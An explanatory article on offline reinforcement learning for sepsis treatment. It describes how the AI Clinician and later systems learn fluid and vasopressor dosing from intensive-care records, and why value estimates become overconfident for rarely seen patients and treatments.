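# Offline reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment and the problem of confident recommendations for rare patients

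## Sepsis dosing and what it means to learn it from hospital records

Offline reinforcement learning for sepsis aims to work out from old intensive-care records how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure medication a patient should get at each stage of the illness. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results may show only much later. "Offline" means that the algorithm never tries a dose on anyone and learns only from records of what doctors did and who survived. The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

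### The illness and its treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that occurs when the body's response to an infection harms the body itself. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline, estimates that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure drops, and organs receive too little blood. Doctors watch the mean arterial pressure, which is the average pressure in the arteries over a whole heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Below roughly 60 mm Hg, blood flow to the organs falls as the pressure falls, and treatment usually aims for 65 mm Hg.

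Doctors raise blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors. The fluids, mostly salt solutions called crystalloids, refill the circulation. Vasopressors are drugs that tighten the blood vessels, and norepinephrine is the standard first choice. Norepinephrine also squeezes blood out of the veins and back towards the heart, as the 2026 review *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* explains, so it can partly replace fluid. Both treatments do harm in excess. Surplus fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm.

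Nearly every study of sepsis dosing uses two further measurements. The first is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, among other causes. A level above 2 millimoles per litre is a warning sign. Under the usual research definition, a patient is in septic shock if, despite adequate fluid, lactate stays above that level and the patient needs vasopressors to keep the pressure at 65. More than 40 percent of such patients die in hospital, according to Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

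The other measurement is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A rise of two points in someone with a suspected infection counts as sepsis. A mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg gives one point for circulation, but even a low dose of norepinephrine gives three. The score can therefore rise because a doctor has started a drug, even while the patient is getting better, which matters to anyone who feeds it to an algorithm.

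### Why the balance is in dispute

Prescott and colleagues suggest giving patients whose organs aren't getting enough blood at least 30 mL of crystalloid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient. If blood pressure stays low, doctors then give vasopressors. In unstable shock, a doctor may start fluids and vasopressors at the same time.

The panel rates the evidence for this advice as low certainty for the fluid volume and very low for the order of treatments. No prospective trial has compared different initial volumes. The support comes from observational studies, such as one of 612 US hospitals in which patients who received about 4 litres died less often than those who received about 1.6 or about 6.1. But doctors chose those volumes partly by how ill the patient looked. An algorithm that learns from hospital records has to cope with the same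 problem. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's guidance suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg, whereas the panel suggests at least that much.

The evidence is no clearer on what to do after the first litres of fluid. Prescott and colleagues pooled four randomised trials, with 3,320 patients, comparing restrictive with liberal fluid in people who were still unwell after initial resuscitation. The relative risk of death was 1.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.10. The panel therefore suggests either strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital. On when to start vasopressors, two small single-centre trials favoured early norepinephrine, while the multicentre CLOVERS trial found no difference in deaths at 90 days. *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation*, an article from June 2026, nonetheless treats it as settled that earlier vasopressors are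 generally better. That is hard to reconcile with CLOVERS, and the guideline panel lists five more trials under way on the question.

Even the target of 65 is set for the average patient. In the main trial behind it, aiming for 80 to 85 did not reduce deaths overall, but it cut the use of dialysis and similar kidney support by 10.5 percentage points among patients with chronic high blood pressure. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) now suggests a lower range, 60 to 65, for patients aged 65 or over. Lactate gives no simple stopping rule either, because the guideline suggests repeated measurements as a guide but advises against continuing fluid until the level returns to normal.

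A null result on average can hide large effects in opposite directions for different people, and the hope for personalised dosing rests on this possibility. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial that gives it some direct support, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2. In the trial's personalised group, doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and started vasopressors early in those whose readings suggested slack blood vessels. These patients needed organ support for a shorter time and received less fluid. Physiologists and doctors devised the rules used in that trial, whereas the proposal in reinforcement learning is to learn them from data.

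### One patient, three time steps

An imaginary 58-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg has pneumonia and has received her first 2.1 litres of fluid. We can divide the time that follows into four-hour steps.

At the first step her mean arterial pressure is 58, her lactate 4.1 and her SOFA score 6. These numbers, along with her age, weight and any other inputs to the system, make up her *state*. Her doctor gives another litre of fluid and no vasopressor. That pair of doses is the *action*. Four hours later her pressure is 61 and her lactate 3.7, which is a new state, and the doctor gives 250 mL of fluid and a low dose of norepinephrine. At the third step her pressure is 68 and her lactate 2.4. Her SOFA score has risen to 8, but only because of the norepinephrine. The doctor stops the extra fluid and continues the norepinephrine, and she eventually goes home alive.

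The *reward* is a number that scores how things went. In the simplest scheme, it is 0 at every step before the end, then 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies. The record doesn't label the litre given at the first step as good or bad, so the algorithm has to work out how much that litre contributed to an outcome that came much later.

A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of several actions. The pattern of treatment that produced the records is also a policy, the clinicians' policy (called the behaviour policy in the technical literature). The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward expected from then on if treatment follows that policy. With the simple reward above, the value is the patient's chance of survival. Most systems also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With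 γ at 0.99, survival two steps away counts as about 0.98.

Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out the standard framework for all this, the *Markov decision process*. It has five parts: the set of states, the set of actions, the probabilities P of moving from one state to another after a given action, the rewards R, and γ. The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and choosing as well as possible afterwards, is then

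Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ open to the doctor there. Go back to the woman's second step, and ignore discounting. Suppose that 60 percent of past patients in her state who got her doses moved on to a state with a survival chance of 0.9, and 40 percent to a state with a chance of 0.6. The value of those doses is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.78. The algorithm does the same sum for every other pair of doses, keeps the highest result as the worth of being in that state, and passes it back to the step before. Repeated often enough, this spreads the news of survival or death backwards from the last step to the first.

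The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. The framework therefore works well only if the state includes the parts of the patient's history that affect what happens next. If the state leaves out the total fluid given so far, for example, a patient who has had two litres can look identical to one who has had seven.

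### Learning without experiments

In a game or a simulator, a reinforcement learning algorithm finds good actions by trying them. A common method is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε, so that every action is eventually tried. If an algorithm did this in an intensive care unit with ε at 5 percent, it would make 18 decisions for a patient who stayed three days, one every four hours, and the chance of at least one random dose would be about 60 percent. Some of those doses would be ones no doctor would consider, such as a high rate of norepinephrine for a patient with normal blood pressure.

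Hospitals do run experiments on sepsis patients, such as the CLOVERS trial. But a randomised trial compares a few strategies that doctors already regard as reasonable, rather than sampling from every possible dose at every hour. It also runs under ethical review and has rules for stopping early.

Offline learning uses past records instead of experiments. Researchers divide each recorded hospital stay into steps, and each step becomes a row of data containing the patient's state, the doctor's action, the reward, and the next state. The algorithm uses thousands of these rows to estimate the transition probabilities, or the values directly, and then derives a policy that may differ from what the doctors did. This can work even if the doctors did not treat patients optimally. If some gave more fluid than others to similar patients, the variation can serve as an experiment, provided the patients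 really were similar. Researchers must also judge the new policy from the same kind of records, using a set of techniques called off-policy evaluation.

Yu and colleagues note that Q-learning, a classic algorithm that learns the values in a table, provably arrives at the right ones if, among other conditions, it visits every combination of state and action infinitely often. An algorithm that can experiment may at least return to combinations it has rarely tried, but one that learns from a fixed set of records can't add to the visits already in them.

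### What the records contain

Most of the work on sepsis dosing draws on four American databases.

| Database | Source | Years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One Boston hospital | 2001–2012 | 53,423 adult intensive-care stays, 38,597 patients |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | The same hospital | 2008–2022 | about 94,000 intensive-care stays, 65,000 patients |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals | 2014–2015 | 200,859 unit stays, 139,367 patients |
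| eRI | US hospitals on a remote-monitoring service | 2003–2016 | the larger archive behind eICU |

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes a database of roughly hourly vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, fluid balance, doctors' and nurses' notes, and dates of death. The median adult stay in intensive care was 2.1 days. The hospital changed its bedside computer system during the years the database covers. The two systems stored fluid intake, which is one of the two things a sepsis policy is supposed to decide, so differently that the team kept their entries in separate tables.

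*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to MIMIC-III. The newer database comes from the same hospital and overlaps with MIMIC-III in time, so it is not an independent check on a policy trained on the older data. Both databases disguise all dates to protect patients, but MIMIC-IV has the advantage of giving the three-year period in which a patient received care, which lets researchers see how practice has shifted.

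For an independent check, researchers use data from Philips Healthcare, a company that monitors intensive care units remotely. The Boston hospital does not take part in the programme. The company's research institute, eRI, keeps the full archive, and Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) drew a public sample from it, eICU, described in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*. *Altered consciousness mediates the effect of hypernatremia, but not hyponatremia, on mortality*, a study that used the sample, reports that the archive covers admissions from 2003 to 2016 and that more than 300 hospitals use the service. The variety of hospitals again has a drawback, because only 152 of the 208 in eICU have any entries in the table for continuous drug infusions, which is where vasopressors appear.

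### Support

These databases are big, but the evidence for a given recommendation depends on how many recorded patients were in a similar state *and* received the dose in question. The *support* of the data is the set of combinations of state and action that appear in the records often enough to learn from.

Suppose a system distinguishes five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. A common state might appear 400 times in the records. If doctors mostly agree on what to do, 340 of those cases may involve just four of the actions, leaving 60 for the other 21. A rare state, such as a patient with liver failure and an unusual mix of readings, might appear only 12 times, so the records would have no examples of at least 13 of the 25 actions in that state.

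So support can fail because either the patient or the treatment is unusual. When the treatment is unusual, there is often a reason. Doctors may avoid a dose in a given situation because they expect it to do harm, and the records then contain no deaths from which an algorithm could learn to avoid it.

No fixed number of cases counts as "often enough," but estimates from very few cases are unreliable. If the true chance of survival after some dose is 60 percent and only three patients are recorded as receiving it, all three will survive about one time in five, and the raw estimate will then be 100 percent.

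A policy in its basic form returns the pair of doses with the highest estimated value, whether that estimate rests on the records of three similar patients or three thousand. A doctor who has never seen a case like the one she is treating can say so and ask a colleague.

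## How the AI Clinician turns patient records into doses

The AI Clinician is a table with 750 rows. Each row pairs one kind of patient condition over a four-hour period with one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* explains how Komorowski's team filled in the table. Other researchers have reused large parts of the method, so its small choices have carried over into later work.

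### From hospital records to 750 states

The team searched MIMIC-III for adults who met the current research definition of sepsis. A patient qualified if doctors had prescribed antibiotics and taken samples to test for infection within a set time of each other, and if the patient's SOFA score was at least 2. The antibiotic or the sample, whichever came first, marked the onset of sepsis.

The team excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have stopped treatment because they judged it futile. In such cases, doctors switch off the vasopressors and the patient soon dies. These decisions don't aim at survival, so an algorithm trained on them could learn poor dosing choices. The team identified these patients indirectly, as those who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. After this and other exclusions, 17,083 admissions remained.

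For each admission, the team took up to 72 hours of data, from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after, and divided them into four-hour steps. Four hours was a compromise between how often hospitals record data and how fast patients change. Each step has 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. Within each step, the team averaged heart-rate readings and added up quantities such as urine output. It filled gaps by carrying the last reading forward for a limited time, and then by borrowing values from similar records.

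The team later released its code through Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* web page. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system from this code and found that the code differs from the published description. It covers 28 hours before onset and 52 after, which makes 20 steps instead of 18, and it uses 47 variables instead of 48. Their version also had 20,090 admissions. These differences are small, but a replication of the AI Clinician isn't necessarily the same system as the one in the paper.

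The team next reduced the 48 numbers from each four-hour step to a single state. It first put the variables on a common scale, so that one measured in the hundreds wouldn't outweigh one measured in single digits. It then grouped the steps using k-means clustering, which places 750 centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. The resulting 750 clusters are the states, and two more states stand for death and survival to discharge. A new patient gets the state whose centre is nearest, even if that centre is far away.

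The team chose 750 clusters because fewer would lump together patients who need different care, and they found that with more than 1,000, many states would contain very little data. They trained each model on 80 percent of the admissions, or 13,666, and stays lasted 14.4 steps on average, which gives about 197,000 steps, or some 260 per state. With 25 possible actions, that averages only roughly ten examples for each combination of state and action, even with 750 clusters. Some combinations have fewer because doctors don't spread their choices evenly.

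### Twenty-five actions and one reward

An action combines the total fluid given over four hours with the highest vasopressor dose in that period. The fluid total includes blood products and background drips, with an adjustment for each fluid's concentration. The team converted the different vasopressors into equivalent doses of norepinephrine, in micrograms per kilogram per minute. For each treatment, level 1 means no dose, and levels 2 to 5 are the quartiles of the non-zero doses, from lowest to highest.

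| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The imaginary woman with pneumonia received a litre of fluid and no vasopressor at her first step, which is fluid level 5 and vasopressor level 1. At her second step she received 250 mL of fluid and a little norepinephrine, which is fluid level 4 and probably vasopressor level 2. When the system recommends a level, the dose it suggests is the median of the doses in that level.

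Quartiles give each non-zero level plenty of examples across the whole database, but the cutoffs reflect one hospital's prescribing habits rather than any medical threshold. Half of the non-zero fluid entries are below 180 mL in four hours, which is very little for resuscitation. The top level includes both 600 mL and three litres, so they count as the same action.

The reward is +100 at the end of the record if the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, and −100 if not. Every earlier step has a reward of zero. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) defends this choice against critics who wanted a reward for keeping blood pressure up. It points out that trials have shown treatments can improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels and still leave patients worse off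 in the long run. The discount factor is 0.99, so a late death counts almost as much as an early one.

### Counting transitions and solving for the best policy

The AI Clinician gets its transition probabilities by counting. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, a public test environment that follows the same recipe, write the rule out:

T(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

Here C(s, a) is the number of times doctors took action *a* in state *s*, and C(s, a, s′) is how many of those times the patient was in state *s′* four hours later. If doctors gave a certain dose to patients in some state 50 times, and 30 of the patients moved to the same next state, the probability of that move is 0.6. These probabilities form the transition matrix.

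Once the matrix exists, the patients drop out of the calculation and the rest is algebra. The team used a method called policy iteration, which starts from a random policy and alternates between two operations. The first works out what each state is worth if treatment follows the current policy, using the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

In this equation, *a* is the action that the current policy picks in state *s*, and it may not be the best action. The second operation uses those values to find the best action in each state and changes the policy to pick it.

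Suppose that after the current policy's dose for our patient's state, 60 percent of patients reach a state worth 70 and 40 percent reach a state worth 20. Her state is then worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20), or 49.5. If another dose splits patients 70 to 30 between the same two states, it is worth about 54.5, and the policy switches to it. That raises the value of every state that leads to hers, so the first operation has to run again. Because the number of states and actions is finite, the process eventually reaches a policy that no switch can improve. This is the best possible policy for the transition matrix, though whether it is also the best for patients depends on how well the matrix describes them.

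As one check on the matrix, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient stays in which treatment followed the clinicians' policy and the patient's state followed the matrix. Simulated mortality was 22.47 percent, against 22.5 percent in the data, and the average length of stay also matched. (The 2018 paper gives 90-day mortality as 18.9 percent for the full group, so the two documents' figures seem to be counted differently.) This match supports the matrix for common sequences of patient states and doses. It is much weaker evidence for doses that doctors rarely gave, because those hardly occur in a simulation of what doctors usually do.

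### The five-count rule

Estimates based on counts are unreliable when the counts are small. The team knew this, so it limited the system to actions that doctors took fairly often by excluding transitions seen fewer than five times. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the five occurrences must be of an action in a given state or of an action followed by a particular next state. Choudhary and colleagues treat the rule as a minimum for the action in the state, which means the policy can't choose an action in a state where it was seen fewer than five times.

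This safeguard stops the system from recommending a dose just because a single patient happened to survive it. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. They conclude that the AI Clinician doesn't suggest decisions that were "nearly never taken in real life".

The same figure means that in the other 237 states, almost a third of the table, at most one decision in 20 matched the recommendation. In their replication, Ji and colleagues found 15 states where at most 1 percent of decisions matched. One of these states appears 632 times in the training data, and doctors chose the recommended action in only 6 of those cases. Six cases are enough to pass the rule, but with so few, a single patient who goes to a different next state changes a transition probability by 17 percentage points.

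Choudhary and colleagues raised the minimum from 5 to 20 to get more accurate probabilities. This left some states with no permitted action, so they removed those states. Their version has 716 states, including three that only mark the end of a stay. They also set the discount factor to 1, so that value equals the chance of survival. In the resulting model, the best possible policy achieves 88 percent survival. Picking at random among the permitted actions, without regard to the patient's condition, achieves 78 percent, only ten points less. The researchers warn against drawing medical conclusions from the model.

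### Choosing one model out of 500

K-means starts from random positions, and different starts can produce different states and so different policies. The team therefore built 500 models, each with its own clustering and random 80 percent of the MIMIC-III admissions. It scored every model on the remaining 20 percent by weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations.

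A single score could be high by luck. To see how much the score depended on which patients were in the sample, the team used bootstrapping. They redrew the sample many times, with some patients repeated and others left out, and calculated a score each time. They used the range of scores to set a lower bound that the policy's true value should exceed with 95 percent confidence. The model with the highest lower bound became the AI Clinician.

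Ranking policies by the lower bound favours one that is dependably good over one with a better but less certain average, which is sensible in medicine. However, the guarantee for a single bound doesn't hold for the highest of 500. If each bound has a 5 percent chance of being too high, about 25 of them will be, and the highest is especially likely to be one of them. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions of their model from different random starts and found no significant differences in their properties, so some of the spread among the team's 500 scores may have come from the scoring rather than from differences between the policies.

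In another comparison, the team kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings. The lower bound for the AI policy was above the upper bound for the clinicians' policy in 66.4 percent of the clusterings. In the rest, the ranges overlapped.

### The headline results

The final test used 79,073 admissions from eRI, which was not used for training or selection. The clinicians' policy had an estimated value of 56.9, and the AI policy 84.5. The middle half of the bootstrap estimates ran from 54.7 to 58.8 for the clinicians and from 84.3 to 87.7 for the AI.

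These scores, on the scale from −100 to +100, can be converted into approximate death rates. The data cover at most 18 steps per patient. After discounting, a patient who survives a full 18-step record contributes about 84 points, and one who survives a 14-step record contributes about 88. For stays of this length, a score of 84.5 implies a death rate of at most about 2 percent. The actual in-hospital death rate was 16.4 percent, which would produce a score close to the clinicians' 56.9.

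The headline figure probably reflects how the scoring method behaves when few recorded patients were treated as the policy advises. Taken at face value, it implies that better doses of two treatments would have saved nearly everyone, which would be very surprising because trials comparing more fluid with less have found no difference in deaths.

The AI policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The eRI patients received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, and would have received them 30 percent of the time under the AI policy. Doctors gave a vasopressor dose very close to the recommended one in 58 percent of cases, and a fluid dose close to it in 36 percent. The 58 percent is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of that agreement was on giving no vasopressor. Doctors gave none 83 percent of the time and the policy recommended none 70 percent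 of the time, so they must have agreed on none in at least 53 percent of cases. When the vasopressor doses differed, doctors had given less than the policy recommended three times out of four.

The team also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

### What the team claimed

In their 2018 paper, Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments is "on average reliably higher" than that of doctors' treatments, and that its recommendations could improve outcomes. They also described the recommendations as clinically interpretable, based on a separate model that ranked variables by how well they predicted whether the system would recommend each drug. The highest-ranked variables were sensible ones, but Komorowski and colleagues later agreed that such a ranking doesn't explain the advice for an individual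 patient.

The paper calls for trials with real-time data before any clinical use. In 2019 the team wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses as a medical device. They described the work as a proof of concept and accepted that this first model could have learned some incorrect decisions.

Imperial College's press release, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, made the bolder claim that the system matched or beat the doctor's decision 98 percent of the time. Hospital records can't establish that about individual decisions, because nobody knows how a patient would have fared on a dose she didn't get. The release also announced plans for trials in British hospitals and for a commercial product.

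The policy learned from 13,666 admissions to one hospital. In the same release, Anthony Gordon, one of the senior researchers, said that the system had learned from 100,000 patients, but most of those were in eRI, which the team used only for testing. His colleague Aldo Faisal compared the 100,000 with the 15,000 or so patients that an intensive care doctor sees in a career, and credited the system with the experience of eight doctors. By his figure, the 13,666 admissions amount to slightly less than one career, although they were all for patients with sepsis, and many of a doctor's patients would not have it.

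### What later systems changed

Work on replacing the 750 states began before the 2018 paper came out. The group had presented an early version with discrete states in 2016. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) replaced the table with a deep Q-network to keep the detail that clustering discards. This neural network takes in a patient's 47 measurements and returns 25 values, one per action. Training moves the network's value for the recorded action closer to the reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step.

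The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Raghu and colleagues therefore used a "double" network, in which one copy chooses the next action and another estimates its value. They kept the four-hour steps and the five-by-five grid of doses, but rewarded survival in hospital instead of survival to 90 days, because too much can happen to a patient in three months that isn't in the data. They estimated that their policies could cut hospital mortality by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, from 13.7 percent.

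The five-count rule has no natural equivalent in a network, because no two patients share exactly the same 47 numbers and so there are no repeated cases to count. The network returns a value for every action, whether or not a doctor ever chose it for a similar patient.

Later that year, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues changed the reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). They kept a large reward at the end, +15 for survival and −15 for death, and added small ones at each step for changes in SOFA score and lactate. Between the imaginary patient's second and third steps, her lactate fell from 3.7 to 2.4, which adds about 1.72 to the reward. Her SOFA score rose by two points, which subtracts only 0.25, but it rose because the doctor started norepinephrine, not because her condition worsened. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* kept the continuous measurements but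 went back to modelling how patients move from one state to the next.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, gave doctors a bigger role. When a patient's SOFA score is below 5, their network learns from the value of what clinicians did, and it searches for better treatments only in sicker patients. They estimated survival at 97.81 percent under their policy, against 83.26 percent for clinicians. Like the AI Clinician's 84.5, this estimate implies that the policy would have saved most of the patients who died.

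More recent systems borrow techniques from language models. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, which learns how much weight to give each of 30 measurements. The policy learns to imitate doctors' decisions, especially those that turned out better than expected. The system keeps the AI Clinician's four-hour steps but cuts its 25 actions to four: nothing, fluid, vasopressor, or both. That leaves more examples of each action, but it no longer recommends how much to give.

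Kumar and colleagues' reward also goes against the 2018 design by penalising death within 48 hours and adding points whenever blood pressure, oxygen and lactate are in a good range. A policy can earn the blood-pressure points by giving more vasopressor, regardless of how that affects the patient a week later. Komorowski and colleagues rewarded only survival to avoid this danger. Kumar and colleagues also generate artificial patient records to make up for rare treatments. These records can balance the training data, but they can't add evidence about what a treatment does, because the generator learned from the same few patients.

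A decision transformer processes a hospital stay as a sequence, much as a language model processes a sentence. It takes past states and actions, together with a target for the total reward, and predicts the next action. *ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds short verbal descriptions of the patient's severity, recent response and current risks, which a small language model converts into numbers. It keeps the 25 doses and the discount of 0.99, but rewards a fall in SAPS-II, a score of how severely ill a patient is, instead of survival.

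ClinSDT also looks for better doses than the one the doctor chose. A second model predicts the results of other doses, and the policy learns from an alternative if its predicted result is better and not too uncertain. The researchers describe the search as local, and it covers doses up to two levels away from the doctor's in each direction. On a five-by-five grid, that includes at least nine of the 25 actions, and all of them if the doctor chose the middle one.

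*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the doses. The model, trained to imitate doctors, takes a patient's measurements as labelled text and assigns a probability to each of the 25 actions. The system draws eight proposals at random from those probabilities. A separate network called the critic, trained on patient outcomes, estimates the value of each proposal. The system sets aside proposals for which the critic's two internal estimates differ too much, unless none would remain, and recommends the one with the highest estimated value.

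The language model is meant to keep the choice close to normal practice while the critic improves on it. But eight draws still let the choice move a fair way from normal practice. If the language model gives an action a probability of only 5 percent, the action has a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of appearing at least once, so the system will recommend it about a third of the time if the critic scores it highest. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that drawing from doctor-like proposals doesn't guarantee that the records contain enough examples of the chosen action.

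Their system is in some ways the closest of these to the original. It uses the same four-hour steps, quartile doses, discount of 0.99 and reward of ±100, which they rescale to ±1. On that scale, they estimate a gain of 0.214 over clinicians, with a 95 percent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Ignoring discounting, that gain corresponds to about 11 percentage points of survival. The test group had 500 patients, of whom 15.2 percent died.

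The main results also still come from MIMIC-III, which holds records of patients whom one Boston hospital treated between 2001 and 2012. Pei and colleagues trained their 2026 language-model policy on 4,043 of these patients, fewer than a third as many as the AI Clinician had.

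## How patients with little data come to receive confident recommendations

The AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations, many of which have almost no recorded examples. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), two of whom had helped build the system, call this space "sparse and vast" in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*. The policy still recommends doses for all 750 states.

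### Why the highest estimate is often a lucky one

Each estimated value is the true value plus an error, and the errors are larger where there are fewer patients. A policy that picks the highest estimate therefore favours actions whose errors happen to be large and positive. If Q̂ is the estimate and Q the true value, then

E[max Q̂(s, a)] ≥ max Q(s, a)

even when each estimate is right on average. E stands for the average over many imaginary repetitions of the data collection.

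Suppose a state appears 400 times in the records, and the true survival rate there is 80 percent whichever dose is given. Doctors chose four of the doses 85 times each, chose ten others six times each, and never chose the remaining eleven. For the four common doses, the recorded survival rate will nearly always fall between 70 and 90 percent. For each rare dose, the chance that all six patients survived is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. The chance that this happened for at least one of the ten is about 95 percent. So the policy will almost always recommend a dose that doctors gave only six times, with an estimated survival rate of 100 percent, although that dose is no better than the others.

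The mistake also spreads to other states. The Bellman equation values a state by its best action, so this state is now valued as if every patient in it survives, and any earlier dose that tends to lead there gets a higher estimate too. An algorithm that could experiment would eventually correct the error, because some patients given the overrated dose would die and its estimate would fall. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that offline learning has no such correction, so the records must already contain plenty of examples of an action.

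A neural network can assign a high value even to a dose that has no examples in the records. It fits one function to all the patients, so its output for an untried dose depends on how that function extends beyond the data. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that this can happen even when the records come from an optimal policy. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes how such overestimates pass backwards from step to step and become permanent. In November 2026, Pei and colleagues wrote that pursuing high estimated value drifts towards treatments that can't be verified from the records.

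When patients are clustered into states, an unusual patient may still land in a well-populated one. K-means puts her in the state with the nearest centre, and as Liu and colleagues note, most of the other patients there may be very unlike her. A large number of records in her state therefore doesn't show that any of them came from someone with her condition.

### Forty patients in one state

Suppose the records hold 40 patients in one state, all at their last step before the outcome is known. Survival earns a reward of +100 and death −100, with no discounting.

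| Treatment | Patients | Survived | Died | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High doses | 35 | 14 | 21 | −20 |
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | +20 |

The first average is (14 × 100 − 21 × 100) / 35 = −20, and the second is (3 × 100 − 2 × 100) / 5 = +20. Since the second is higher, the policy recommends no treatment for every future patient in this state. The five-count rule doesn't prevent this, because five examples are enough to pass it.

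One more death among the five would have brought their average down to −20, a tie. If 60 percent of such patients die with or without treatment, two or fewer deaths among five would still occur 32 percent of the time. Even if 80 percent died without treatment, a result this good would occur about 6 percent of the time, which is often enough to matter in a table with hundreds of states. A 95 percent confidence interval for survival without treatment runs from about 15 to 95 percent and contains the whole interval for survival with high doses, about 24 to 58 percent.

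The doctor at the bedside would see only a recommendation of no fluid and no vasopressor. The five patients may have gone untreated because their doctors could see that they were less ill. This is a separate source of error, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

A stricter minimum, such as the 20 cases that Choudhary and colleagues require, would rule out the untreated option here even if it really were better. Any minimum has this drawback, because a treatment that doctors seldom use has few records whether it is harmful or merely unfashionable. Lowering each estimate by a margin for its uncertainty is another possible remedy, with a similar drawback.

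### Too little treatment for the sickest patients

Something like the worked example happened with real records. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard algorithm to 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, whose organs are failing fastest or most widely. The researchers, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, saw little clinical sense in this. They did not report how often it occurred.

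Their explanation is that nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway. The records therefore link aggressive treatment with death and include almost no patients who went without it. The algorithm can then rate a rarely tried alternative above treatments known to have poor outcomes.

Whether an algorithm recommends a treatment with no recorded cases depends partly on its starting values and reward scale. In a table-based algorithm, an entry without data keeps its starting value, which is often zero. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, zero corresponds to even odds of survival. If 60 percent of patients died on every treatment that doctors tried, each of those treatments scores −20, and the untried one ranks highest. With rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death, a starting value of zero would mean certain death, and the untried treatment would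 rank lowest. The five-count rule keeps the AI Clinician from recommending untried treatments, but not from recommending a treatment because five patients happened to survive on it.

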